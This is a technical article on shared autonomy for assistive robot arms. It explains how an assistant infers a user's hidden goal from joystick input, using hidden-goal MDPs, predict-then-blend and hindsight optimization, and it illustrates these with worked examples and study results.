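# Shared Autonomy as a Test of Decision-Theoretic Assistance and Assistance Games

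## An assistant that does not know what its user wants

Shared autonomy is an arrangement in which a person and an automated system both help control a robot toward the person's goal. A standard example is a person in a power wheelchair who uses a joystick to steer a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm toward a cup on a table that also holds a bottle. Software adds to the arm's motion or corrects it, which is called assistive teleoperation. The software gets the position of both objects from a camera and may plan a better path to either one than the person can steer, but it has not been told which object the person wants.

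Theorists have built general models of assistants that do not know what their users want. One is the assistance game, in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. A wheelchair-mounted robot arm is a simple enough case to test such models with real people using a joystick.

### Seven motions on a two-axis stick

A robot arm needs six degrees of freedom, or independent motions, to place its gripper at any point and angle. Three set the position and three set the orientation. Opening and closing the gripper adds a seventh. A power wheelchair's joystick has two axes, so the person needs at least four control modes and a button to switch between them, as Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa point out in *Shared Control in Modal Teleoperation*. For example, one mode could control horizontal movement, one height and roll, one pitch and yaw, and one the gripper.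 This is called modal control, and Xiao and Cossovich (2026) still describe it in *VoiceGuard* as the typical way to drive such an arm.

Controlling a robot arm with a joystick is slow. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used the JACO, a commercial wheelchair arm, every day at home. All three had trouble changing modes, and they often left tasks such as eating to their caregivers. In a second study, six able-bodied participants used a similar arm to dial 911, pour water and unscrew a jar. They spent an average of 17.4% of their time changing modes while the arm stood still. Each made more than 100 switches over about half an hour without getting significantly faster. Their joystick had three axes and so needed only three modes; a two-axis joystick should be worse. Styler, Deng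 and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users*, cite an expert user who could take up to 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to the mouth.

### Why users do not just name the goal

Spoken requests can tell an assistant what its user wants, up to a point. In Xiao and Cossovich's prototype, a language model turns a spoken request into a structured command, and a separate program checks the command before the arm moves. The system handled 55 of 60 test utterances correctly and completed 16 of 20 deliveries, but the tests used lab members and a fixed tray, and have not yet included wheelchair users. A request like "Bring that" doesn't specify the object, and the microphone picks up caregivers as easily as the user. Each pair of object and destination also needs its own trained module, built from 50 demonstrations,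 so a person who wants something slightly different has no command for it.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) argue in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* that showing a goal by steering toward it is often natural and faster than picking it from a screen, and that it lets a person switch to another object or grip halfway. Herlant and her colleagues saw participants change their minds mid-motion about where to grip an item.

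Naming the goal also does not guarantee that the arm will reach it. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. The model succeeded in 8.3% of runs on a real arm when instructed to do tasks such as stacking cups. People controlling the arm alone succeeded in 34.5%. When the model controlled the arm and a person could take over at any moment, success rose to 77.4%.

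Some people also simply want direct control. Styler and colleagues tested ten power wheelchair users, who preferred full joystick control to launching ready-made automatic actions, although they found the joystick more mentally demanding. The researchers recruited them at a wheelchair sports event, and most needed little help with eating, so the result may not apply to people with severe impairments.

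### The goal as a hidden state

The standard model of a task done in steps is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states (where the arm is), actions (the motions it can make), a rule for how each action changes the state, and a cost for each step, say one unit per centimetre of travel. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cost-to-go of a state is the expected total cost from there until the arm reaches the goal. If the arm has a clear path to a cup 30 centimetres away, the cost-to-go is 30. If the assistant knows the goal, the best action is the one that minimises the immediate cost plus the cost-to-go afterwards.

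An assistant that does not know its user's goal faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden and the decision-maker has to infer it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) models shared autonomy this way. The state consists of the robot arm's position and the user's goal. Only the goal is hidden, so the problem is what other researchers call a hidden-goal MDP. The user's joystick inputs serve as observations, and the robot has a belief, which is a probability distribution over the user's possible goals.

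Updating the belief takes a model of how people steer. Nobody pushes a joystick perfectly, and *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a survey, describes the control channels open to people with motor impairments as noisy and tiring to use. Javdani and colleagues therefore assume a noisily rational user, one who makes better pushes more often than worse ones, with the probability falling exponentially in the cost:

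p(u | x, g) = exp(V(x) − Q(x, u))

Here u is the push, x the arm's position and g the goal. Q is the cost of making that push and then continuing to g, and V is a smoothed minimum of Q over all possible pushes, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The robot computes this probability for every goal and applies Bayes' rule.

Suppose the robot gives the cup and the bottle even odds, and the user pushes left. Under the model, a person who wants the cup makes that push with probability 0.6, and a person who wants the bottle with probability 0.2. The push is three times likelier under the cup, and the new belief in the cup is

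(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75.

After a second such push, the belief rises to (0.75 × 0.6) / (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2) = 0.9. The odds have gone from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. An equally informative push the other way would bring the belief back to 0.75.

Multiplying the odds by three after each push is valid only if the second push is independent of the first, given the goal and the arm's position. If the user is just holding the stick over for another moment, the second push adds less evidence than that, and the robot will become overconfident. The robot can also become overconfident by treating the arm's path as evidence. Once it is helping, its own actions partly determine that path, so inferring the goal from the path makes it more confident of whatever it already believed. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by counting only the user's inputs as evidence.

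A deeper limit is that the same motion can serve several purposes. A person who reaches for an apple may want it put on a plate or handed to somebody. In *I See What You Want*, Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models camera images of the robot at work, but no instruction, and asked them to describe the operator's purpose. For similarity to reference descriptions, where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.554 and a model the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.821. In their robot trials, the operator still reviews the guess before the arm acts on it.

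### Guess a goal, then blend

Most systems do not plan with the whole belief. They pick the likeliest goal and mix in help toward it only as confidence in the guess rises, a design that Javdani and colleagues call predict-then-blend. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, showed that many existing forms of assistance fit one formula, which they had introduced the year before:

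robot's motion = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the user's command, P is the motion the robot would make toward its predicted goal, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the robot's share of control. At α = 0 the person has full control, and at α = 1 the robot does. The robot can guess the goal by comparing the person's path so far with the most efficient path to each object. If the arm has used 8 units of effort and needs at least 7 more to reach the bottle, the total is 15. The best route from the start would have taken 10, so a person heading for the bottle would have wasted 5, which makes the bottle an unlikely goal. A cruder method is to pick the nearest object.

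How fast α should rise with confidence depends on how often the robot's guess is wrong. Dragan and Srinivasa had eight students grasp one of two objects with a timid robot, which never took full control, and with an aggressive one, which took charge as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. The experimenters made the prediction wrong in half the tasks. A wrong prediction added 30.1 seconds on average, and the aggressive robot made the delay worse. On hard tasks with a correct prediction, the aggressive robot was faster for every participant. The researchers estimated that aggressive help is better overall if the robot is wrong less than 16% of the time. That would favour taking charge at a belief of 0.9 and holding back at 0.75, but a study with eight people and two objects is weak evidence for an exact threshold.

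When the robot set off toward the wrong object, users quickly pushed against it, which lowered its confidence and gave them back control. But Herlant, Weinstein-Raun and Srinivasa warn that a person cannot overpower a robot that is wrong and highly confident, especially when it moves the arm in directions that the current joystick mode does not cover. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, cap α at 0.8 so that the person always has some influence. If both commands are at full strength and directly opposed, though, the arm still moves the robot's way at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of full speed. The push therefore has to work by changing the robot's estimate, which it does in their system because confidence depends partly on whether the two commands agree. The person usually cannot see the robot's belief, as *What Is My Robot Thinking?*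 (2026) points out, and so may not know what to correct.

### Hedging, deference and the value of information

Predict-then-blend gives little help while its guess about the goal is weak, even when some help would suit every candidate goal. Hedging means choosing actions that are good on average over the possible goals instead of committing to the most likely one. Suppose the cup and the bottle are 20 centimetres apart, and the gripper is 40 centimetres back from the midpoint between them. If the gripper moves straight ahead for the first 20 centimetres, the whole trip is 1.1 centimetres longer than the direct route, whichever object the person wants. If it moves straight towards the cup for that distance, the trip is no longer than necessary if the person wants the cup, but 4.2 centimetres longer if they want the bottle. At even odds, committing to the cup therefore adds 2.1 centimetres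 on average, compared with 1.1 for hedging. When the probability that the person wants the cup is 0.9, committing adds only 0.4 on average. The two moves break even at a probability of about 0.73, so hedging matters early, while the goals still lie in roughly the same direction. Hindsight optimization, an approximation that averages cost-to-go over the goals, turns this kind of comparison into a control rule.

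An assistant defers when it lets the person's current input or veto decide what happens, even against its own estimate of what they want. Suppose a robot puts the probability that the user wants the cup at 0.9, and the user pushes the joystick toward the bottle. A robot that treats the push only as evidence might lower that probability to 0.75 and still favour the cup. A robot that defers moves toward the bottle. If the push was a tremor, deferring wastes a second or two. But if the person has changed their mind, or wants something missing from the robot's list of goals, the estimate is wrong, and giving it more weight would make the help worse.

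The assistant might also try to find out more. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting, rather than acting now. Suppose going for the wrong object wastes 30 seconds, close to the delay from a wrong prediction in Dragan and Srinivasa's study, and no hedge is available. At even odds, a blind guess loses 15 seconds on average, so a 4-second question that removes all doubt is worth asking. At a belief of 0.9, the expected loss is only 3 seconds, so the question takes longer than the time it saves. Dragan and Srinivasa suggested that a robot could choose actions that help it tell its hypotheses apart. Javdani and colleagues expected constant questioning to frustrate users, and saw little need for it because a person at a joystick keeps supplying evidence anyway. Which view is right depends on how much a robot learns by just waiting, and that varies with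 the task.

### What an arm on a table can test

With many kinds of help, it is hard to tell afterwards what the person wanted, and so whether the helper guessed right. In a robot arm study, the experimenter can assign the goal. Dragan and Srinivasa told each participant which object to grasp and withheld this from the predictor, except in trials meant to test correct predictions. Experimenters can then measure help by the seconds saved and by how much the person had to move the joystick. They can also detect mistakes, because the joystick log records when a user pushes back against what the arm is doing, which the user can do at once.

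Assigned goals rule out the changes of mind that make steering attractive. Operating time also doesn't measure everything people care about. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users*, Styler, Deng and colleagues (2025) had twelve power wheelchair users do kitchen tasks by joystick alone and with a system that carried out the fine movements when they tapped an object on a screen. The assistance reduced both operating time and workload, but six participants preferred it, five preferred the joystick, and one had no preference.

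## Fern and colleagues' hidden-goal assistant

The hidden-goal MDP comes from research on software assistants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), Fern, Natarajan and colleagues wanted a single model for email sorters, file finders and homes that open doors for their residents, so that designers would not need separate rules for each. They had published an early version in 2007 as the "assistant POMDP". The 2014 paper adds theorems on how hard it is to help someone whose goal is hidden and how well a simple assistant can do.

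### The person as part of the environment

A hidden-goal MDP has nine components, written (S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G):

- S is the set of states of the world, which the person and the assistant can both see, and G is a finite list of goals the person may have.
- A is the set of actions open to the person, and A′ the set open to the assistant.
- T gives the probability of each next state after an action by either of them.
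- R gives the reward for each action, from the person's point of view. A cost is a negative reward.
- π is the person's policy: the probability of each action, given the state and the goal.
- I_S and I_G are the probability distributions of the starting state and the goal.

Each episode starts with a randomly drawn state and goal, and the goal stays fixed. The person and the assistant take turns, one action each, until one of them reaches the goal or time runs out. The assistant sees everything except the goal, and it tries to maximise the expected total reward. Because the person's earlier actions are evidence about the goal, the assistant's choice can depend on the whole history, not just the present state.

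A′ usually includes an action that does nothing, called noop, so the assistant can decline to help. In the 2007 version, Fern and colleagues let the assistant take several actions in a row, and noop returned the turn to the person. The cost of a noop was the expected cost of the person's next action.

The person's policy π is a fixed rule. The person need not act well, but has no memory and does not know that the assistant exists. The assistant can therefore treat the person as part of the environment, with action probabilities that depend on the hidden goal. Suppose a person walks through a grid of rooms, loses 1 point for each door they open, and wants gold that lies to the north. If the assistant opens the north door, the person walks through and loses nothing. If it opens the east door, the person still opens the north door and loses 1 point. An assistant that knew the goal could work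 out these consequences in advance and would face an ordinary MDP. With eight possible goals, there are eight such MDPs, and the assistant does not know which one it is in.

A person modeled as following a fixed policy cannot deliberately show the assistant what they want, as a player in an assistance game can.

### Why optimal help is hard to compute

Fern and Tadepalli (2010) proved in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that hidden-goal MDPs are not much easier to solve in the worst case than general POMDPs, even though a hidden-goal MDP has only one hidden fact, which never changes. In a general POMDP, anything about the world can be hidden, and what is hidden can change at every step. Fern and Tadepalli showed that deciding whether any assistant can reach a given average reward within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems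 that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no fast method solves them all.

The result holds even with deterministic dynamics, where the effect of each action on the world is certain. Deterministic dynamics make POMDPs in general easier (NP-complete, which most computer scientists believe is a lower level of difficulty), but they don't help here because the person's policy can still be random.

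The proof turns a known hard problem into a problem of assistance. The person and the assistant take turns setting the variables of a logical formula made of several clauses, and the person sets theirs by flipping a coin. The person's goal is one of the clauses, chosen at random and hidden from the assistant, which earns 1 if that clause is true at the end. The assistant can be certain of earning 1 only if it has a strategy that makes every clause true however the coins fall. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

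Suppose the two clauses are "x or y" and "not x or not y", so both are true only when x and y differ. If the person sets x first, the assistant can set y to the opposite value and always earn 1. If the assistant has to set y first, that makes one clause true and leaves the other to the coin flip, so it earns 0.75 on average. This is easy to work out with two variables, but each additional coin flip doubles the number of histories that the assistant's strategy must cover.

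Fern and colleagues call such instances "quite pathological". The person flips the same coin whatever their goal is, so their actions give the assistant practically no information until the episode ends, too late to use. By contrast, someone steering a robot arm toward a cup reveals a good deal about their goal within a second or two. On the usual beliefs about PSPACE, the theorem rules out a method that is both fast and optimal for every hidden-goal MDP, but it doesn't establish how hard the everyday ones are.

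### Help that costs nothing to refuse

Fern and Tadepalli restricted the model to get a guarantee for a simple assistant. In their helper-action MDP, each of the person's actions has a matching helper action, such as opening the north door for someone who may walk north. The assistant takes a helper action, and then the person acts. The reward is 1 if the person takes the matching action and 0 otherwise.

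For each state and goal, the person has a set of acceptable actions. If the offered action is in the set, the person always takes it. If not, they take one of the acceptable actions instead, and the offer has no effect on what happens next. A wrong offer therefore has the same result as no offer, so the assistant never has a reason to withhold one. The model's rules also make the assistant defer to the person, who has the final say at every step. Fern and Tadepalli argue that this suits many real tools, including autocomplete.

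An assistant that knew the goal could make an acceptable offer at every step. The regret of an ordinary assistant, meaning the reward it loses compared with the one that knows, is therefore just the number of offers the person refuses. Keeping that number as low as possible is still PSPACE-complete if the environment is random. But a very simple rule comes with a good guarantee:

The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done. For each action, it adds up the prior probabilities of the listed goals for which that action is acceptable. It then offers the action with the highest total.

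The rule is myopic because it accounts only for whether the person will accept the next offer. It also ignores evidence from the person's actions that makes a goal unlikely but not impossible, so that goal keeps its full prior weight.

### Why each refusal halves the uncertainty

Fern and Tadepalli proved that the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is the sum over all goals g of p(g) × log₂(1/p(g)), where p(g) is the prior probability of goal g. The proof takes five steps.

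1. Let M be the total prior probability of the goals still on the list, so that M = 1 at the start. Say that a goal fits an action if the action is acceptable for that goal, and let W(a) be the total prior probability of the listed goals that fit action a. The assistant offers the action with the largest W. Call it a.
2. Suppose the person refuses and takes action b. Their goal cannot fit a, because they would have accepted, and it must fit b. So every goal that stays on the list fits b and does not fit a.
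3. If W(a) is at least M/2, crossing off the goals that fit a removes at least half of M. If W(a) is less than M/2, then W(b) is also less than M/2, because a had the largest total, and all the remaining goals fit b. Either way, at most M/2 is left.
4. After n refusals, M is therefore at most 1/2ⁿ. The person's real goal g never leaves the list, so p(g) is at most 1/2ⁿ, which means that n is at most log₂(1/p(g)).
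5. Averaging this limit over the goals, each weighted by its probability, gives the entropy.

With eight equally likely goals, log₂ 8 = 3, so the person refuses at most three offers. If there are four goals with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the limits for the individual goals are 1, 2, 3 and 3 refusals. The expected number is at most

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75.

The bound does not depend on the length of the task. If a person has one of eight equally likely goals and walks through a hundred doors, the assistant will still open the wrong door at most three times. Identifying the goal would also take three yes-or-no answers. Fern and Tadepalli find the bound satisfying because the person would have to convey that much information to communicate the goal directly.

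No assistant can do much better in every case. For example, if a path forks three times to reach one of eight goals, and the person is equally likely to need left or right each time, any assistant will guess wrong half the time, so the person will refuse 1.5 offers on average. That is half the upper bound, and the researchers left open where the best possible guarantee lies between these two bounds.

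The simple rule needs a prior, which may be wrong. If it is, the bound grows by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the assumed one, a standard measure of how much they differ. For example, if the assistant has the probabilities of the four goals above in reverse order (1/8, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2), the limits for the individual goals become 3, 3, 2 and 1 refusals, and the average rises by the divergence, 0.875, from 1.75 to 2.625. An assistant that knows nothing about the probabilities can treat all four goals as equally likely, and then never has more than log₂ 4 = 2 refusals. If the prior gives the person's real goal a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds.

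If each goal has only one acceptable action in each state, the person does the same thing whatever the assistant offers. All offers are equally informative, so the assistant has no reason to pass over the one most likely to be accepted, and the myopic rule is optimal. When several actions are acceptable, an offer can influence which one the person takes, and planning ahead can help. In Fern and Tadepalli's example, a person starts in a corner of a small grid. A good plan guarantees at most one refusal for any goal, but a plan that begins by offering the door on the right can lead to two.

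### Doors, recipes and folders

For their experiments, Fern and colleagues returned to the general model and built an assistant that approximates optimal help. Like Javdani and colleagues' later robot arm, it keeps a belief over the goals and starts by assuming that the user is noisily rational. If the task is small enough, it then adjusts that assumption to fit the actual user's habits. It chooses actions by hindsight optimization, as if the goal were about to become known, so it doesn't value actions for the information they might provide. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) extends the approximation to assistance games and finds that it is exact when both players can independently work out which action stands for which goal.

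Twelve graduate students in computer science tested the assistant in two computer games. The experimenters assigned the goals and hid them from the assistant. They assigned the goals because users in earlier informal trials had changed theirs halfway, as Fern and colleagues explained in a 2006 version of the work. The study's design therefore satisfied the model's assumption that goals stay fixed.

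In the doorman game, the student fetched an object, such as wood or gold, from a grid of 49 squares. Every move required an open door, and each door closed after one step. After each of the student's actions, the assistant could open one door. Fern and colleagues tested the assistant with two ways of estimating costs, and it saved 55% and 51% of the student's actions on average. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%. An assistant that knew the goal would have saved only 78%, because the student always had to open the first door alone.

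The students never played without help. The researchers compared each run with the fewest actions a perfect player would have needed alone. Real students would probably have needed more, so the savings may be understated. Some students took the same route every time, whichever door was open. The assistant can handle such people only after it learns which routes they find acceptable.

The kitchen game had eight recipes and two shelves with three ingredients each. The assistant could open shelves, fetch ingredients, mix and heat. It could not pour, because pouring is irreversible, and it could not put an ingredient back. It kept acting until it judged that doing nothing was best, and then the student took a turn. One version of the assistant saved 54% of the student's actions and tended to wait until one recipe was much likelier than the rest. Another version acted more readily and saved 64%.

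In 2007 the researchers did not know why the two versions differed. The reason may be that they made different assumptions about future help. The cautious version evaluated actions as if it would soon know the goal and could go on helping from then on, so waiting appeared to do little harm. The bolder version evaluated them as if the student would have to finish alone after the assistant's next action, which made waiting appear harmful. If this is right, the hindsight approximation can make an assistant too passive, because it assumes the assistant will get information that may not arrive.

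The researchers also tested whether looking further ahead would help, using simulated users built from the students' recorded actions. In the doorman game, the deepest search raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but the time per decision rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen game, searching deeper made no significant difference. The doorman result probably overstates the benefit of searching deeper, because the search planned with the exact policy that the simulated user followed. The assistant could not ask questions in either game, so the results apply only to what it can learn by watching.

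The third experiment used real data from an office tool. FolderPredictor, which Bao and Dietterich describe in *FolderPredictor*, suggests three folders whenever a user opens or saves a file. The dialog box starts in the first folder, and the other two are one click away. Fern and colleagues replayed 810 recorded requests over a hierarchy of 226 folders. With the Windows default, users needed 2.6 clicks on average to reach the right folder. The existing predictor reduced this to 1.37, and the new assistant reduced it to 1.23.

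Most of the saving, then, came from the hand-built predictor, and the general model improved on it by about 10%. Unlike the old predictor, the new assistant revised its suggestions when the user ignored them and gave some probability to every folder in the hierarchy. The old predictor considered only folders that the user had visited before and the folders that contained them, so it gave many possible destinations zero probability. Each of these changes reduced clicks by itself, and the two together reduced them further. But the user was a simulation that accepted a suggestion whenever it shortened the path and otherwise took the best route. The result shows that the assistant works for people who behave as the helper-action model assumes, but not whether real users behave that way.

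### When unwanted help costs the user

Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues (2022) report in *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* that people overuse bad assistance and underuse good assistance. Ignoring an offer on a screen also takes some attention. *The Need for an Interaction Cost Model in Adaptive Interfaces* argues that decision-theoretic assistants should explicitly account for such demands on the user. The "assistive-POMDP" of *More Than Irrational* (2025), for example, does so by penalizing the assistant for intervening, though it still treats the person as part of the environment.

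Fern and Tadepalli themselves wrote that it may be unrealistic to assume the user doesn't take the assistant into account. Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, instead model the user and the assistant as two agents who each make a sequence of decisions.

A robot arm fits the helper-action model even less well. The person and the robot move it at the same time, so the person never separately accepts or refuses an action. The evidence is also noisier, while the entropy proof assumes that a refusal always means the offered action was unacceptable. If a tremor pushes the joystick the wrong way and the robot interprets this as a refusal, the simple rule permanently eliminates the real goal. Bayesian updating can correct such a mistake, but the halving argument no longer applies.

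The most important difference is that the person cannot ignore a moving arm. If the arm heads for the bottle when the person wants the cup, the person has to make it come back. Wrong moves in Dragan and Srinivasa's study caused delays of about 30 seconds each, so three would waste a minute and a half, whereas three refusals would be an excellent result in the helper-action model. A wrong move also leaves the arm in a different place, but the proof requires that a refused offer change nothing.

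When unwanted help can set the person back, the assistant should act only if the action is likely enough to be correct. Suppose a correct action saves the person an amount b, a wrong one wastes an amount c, and p is the probability that the action is correct. Acting is better than doing nothing only if p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, so p must exceed c/(b + c). For the doorman, c is zero, so any chance of being right is enough. In the kitchen, a correct ingredient saves the student one fetch and a wrong one has to go back on the shelf, so the threshold is about 1/2. For an arm that saves 10 seconds when it is right and wastes 30 when it is wrong, the threshold is 0.75.

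The first kitchen study, which had seven recipes, already showed this effect. Fern and colleagues found savings of only about 40%. Most recipes shared ingredients, so the student's early actions revealed little about which one the student was making, and the assistant preferred doing nothing to fetching something the student might have to put back. But shared ingredients also help, because the assistant can safely fetch an ingredient that every likely recipe needs, even before the goal is clear.

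## A robot arm that moves toward several possible goals at once

Fern and colleagues' kitchen assistant could safely fetch an ingredient that every likely recipe needed. Similarly, a robot arm can move forward while the cup and the bottle both lie ahead. Javdani and colleagues built a joystick controller around this idea in 2015, and Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) described it more fully in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*.

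### Joystick control as a hidden-goal problem

The model is a hidden-goal MDP with continuous motion in place of doors and folders:

- The state consists of x, the position and angle of the gripper, and the hidden goal g.
- The user input u is the joystick push, converted into the velocity the arm would have without assistance.
- The robot action a is the velocity that the software adds.
- The goal g is one object from a fixed list, and it stays the same throughout the task.
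- The cost is a constant k for each time step while the gripper is further than a distance δ from the object. Inside δ, the cost falls in a straight line to zero.

The researchers chose this cost by hand because they had noticed people move fast and steadily when far from an object, then slow down near it to line up the gripper. The robot minimises the same cost it attributes to the user, so it also eases off near a likely object, which leaves the person room to adjust the grip.

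As in Fern and colleagues' model, the user acts as if there were no assistant. At each step, the robot sees the user's push and chooses its own action a, and the arm carries out both. In the 2015 version, only the robot's action moved the arm, and the cost included a penalty, (a − u)², for departing from the user's command u. When the robot uses a linear approximation of its costs, both versions move the arm by the user's push plus the assistance. The push always reaches the arm at full strength, whereas predict-then-blend scales it down as the robot's share of control rises.

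A robot can usually grasp an object in several ways. In one example, Javdani and colleagues gave a ball 16 possible grasps. For each object, the robot considers only the best grasp, because it can choose how to pick the object up. But the person decides which object they want, so the robot has to average across objects.

### The control loop

The robot repeats these steps 50 times a second:

1. It reads the gripper's position x and the joystick push u.
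2. For each object, it calculates how probable that push would be if the person wanted the object, and updates its belief b with Bayes' rule.
3. For each object, it works out Q_g(x, u, a), the cost of adding motion a now and then finishing the task in the best way for goal g.
4. It averages these costs, using the belief as weights:

   Q(b, u, a) = Σ_g b(g) Q_g(x, u, a)

5. It picks a motion that lowers this average. Searching every possible motion would take too long, so it follows the slope of Q downhill.
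6. The arm moves, and the loop starts again.

Step 3 requires an assumption about what the person will do next. The researchers considered simulating the person's future pushes, but in their experiments the robot assumed that the person would let go and leave it to finish alone. This makes each Q_g a short formula based on distance, which is why the loop can run so fast. It also means that errors in the model of the user affect only the belief, not Q_g.

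### Why the estimated cost is too low

To act optimally, the robot would need the best policy π, a rule that chooses every motion from the evidence so far. The lowest expected cost is

V*(b) = min_π Σ_g b(g) V_g^π(x)

where V_g^π(x) is the cost-to-go from x under policy π if the person wants g. The robot cannot see g, so a single policy has to serve every goal. Finding that policy would mean planning for every way the person might push at every later moment, which is intractable with continuous motion. Hindsight optimization swaps the minimum and the average:

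V^HS(b) = Σ_g b(g) min_π V_g^π(x)

The robot computes the best policy for each goal separately, as if it were about to be told the goal. This replaces one hard problem with a few easy ones, such as finding the cost of a direct path to the cup.

The swap can lower the estimate but never raise it, because the best policy for any one goal costs no more on that goal than a policy that has to serve all of them. Averaging over the goals preserves this inequality, so V^HS(b) is never greater than V*(b).

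Suppose the gripper is midway between two objects, each 10 centimetres away and equally likely to be the goal. V^HS is 10 centimetres. Without more evidence, the robot would have to try one object. Half the time it would be wrong and travel 10 centimetres out and 20 back, so its average distance would be 20 centimetres. If the person clearly pushes the joystick toward one object before the robot moves, it travels only 10 centimetres. V^HS is therefore accurate if the evidence arrives before the goals require different motions.

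POMDP researchers call the method QMDP and usually trace it to *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). A survey, *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), says its main idea is to assume that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that the method is optimistic for POMDPs in general, not only when the hidden part is a goal.

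An optimistic estimate sometimes ranks the actions wrongly. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) gives a small example in which the best achievable value is 0.5. QMDP assumes that an action w will reveal the hidden state and let the agent guess correctly afterwards, so it ranks w above two actions that are better. The cautious kitchen assistant may have waited too long for the same reason. Javdani and colleagues expected this to be less of a problem with a joystick, because the person keeps supplying evidence.

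### Two objects ahead of the gripper

The earlier hedging example with the cup and bottle shows how the averaging works in a single step. If the gripper is at (0, 0) and the objects are at (−10, 40) and (10, 40), in centimetres, each object is √(10² + 40²) = 41.2 centimetres away.

If the gripper moves 10 centimetres straight ahead, its distance to each object falls to √(10² + 30²) = 31.6 centimetres, a gain of 9.6 centimetres. A 10-centimetre step toward the left object brings it 10.0 centimetres closer to that object and 8.5 closer to the right one, an average of 9.2 if both are equally likely to be the goal. Moving toward the left object is better only if the probability that it is the goal is above about 0.74, which is close to the break-even point in the earlier example.

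The robot can move in any direction, so it doesn't have to choose between these two steps. While both objects are further away than δ, each contributes an arrow of the same length pointing from the gripper to the object. The robot multiplies each arrow by its belief that the object is the goal, then adds the arrows together. When the two beliefs are equal, the sideways parts cancel and the sum points straight ahead. When the belief in the left object is 0.75, the sum points 7 degrees to the left, half of the 14 degrees needed to aim at that object. The arm turns gradually as the belief changes, with no threshold at which it commits to one object.

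The length of the sum determines how strongly the robot helps. At (0, 0), the two arrows point in nearly the same direction, so the sum is long whatever probability the robot assigns to each goal. At (0, 40), midway between the objects, the arrows point in opposite directions and cancel when those probabilities are equal. The table compares the robot's help at the two positions, where 100% is the help it would give if it knew the goal.

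| Belief in the left object | Help from 40 cm back | Help from midway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 80% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Javdani and colleagues plotted the same contrast in 2015. They measured confidence as the difference between the highest and lowest goal probabilities, which is zero when the goals are equally likely. When the arm was midway between the goals, help rose in proportion to confidence, much as in predict-then-blend. When the arm was further back, the robot made progress even at zero confidence.

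Between these two positions, the robot's help decreases automatically. At even odds, it still gives 71% of full help when the gripper is 10 centimetres short of the line between the objects. On the line it gives none, and the person has to show which way to go. But if the robot believes one object is even slightly likelier to be the goal, the arm drifts toward it even when the person has let go of the joystick. At a probability of 0.55, it moves at a tenth of full speed.

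Hedging can also cover height and rotation. A fork above a plate has to point down no matter which piece of food the person wants, so the robot can turn the fork before inferring which one it is. Users with a two-axis joystick then don't have to switch modes to make that turn themselves.

The robot averages costs rather than finished plans, and the difference can matter when there are obstacles. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) found cases in which the user's path and the robot's path passed safely on opposite sides of an obstacle, but blending the two commands steered the arm into it. If the cost function includes collisions, a planner can reject such a motion because it has a high cost for every goal. Javdani and colleagues used a simple distance cost that did not include collisions.

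### How the arm can confirm its own guess

A robot that treats the arm's path as evidence of the person's goal creates a feedback loop. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to the left object being the goal, the person lets go of the joystick, and the robot moves the arm left. If each small movement triples the robot's odds that the left object is the goal, the probability rises to 0.82 and then to 0.93 without any input from the person.

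The robot therefore needs to ask how probable each push was from the position where the person made it, and ignore how the arm got there:

p(u₁, …, u_t | g) = p(u₁ | x₁, g) × … × p(u_t | x_t, g)

The formula uses the positions x₁ to x_t only to account for where the arm was at each push. If the person lets go while the arm is still far from every object, the belief stays at 0.6.

The robot's motion still affects the positions from which it judges later pushes, and near an object, the position alone can shift the belief. The cost per time step is k far from an object and falls toward zero within δ of it. A person who pauses 3 centimetres from the cup incurs a low cost if they want the cup, but the full k if they want the bottle further on, so the model treats the pause as evidence for the cup. For example, suppose k is 0.1 and the gripper is δ/2 from the cup. Each step without a push multiplies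 the odds in favour of the cup by e^0.05, or about 1.05. After one second, or 50 steps, the odds have risen twelvefold.

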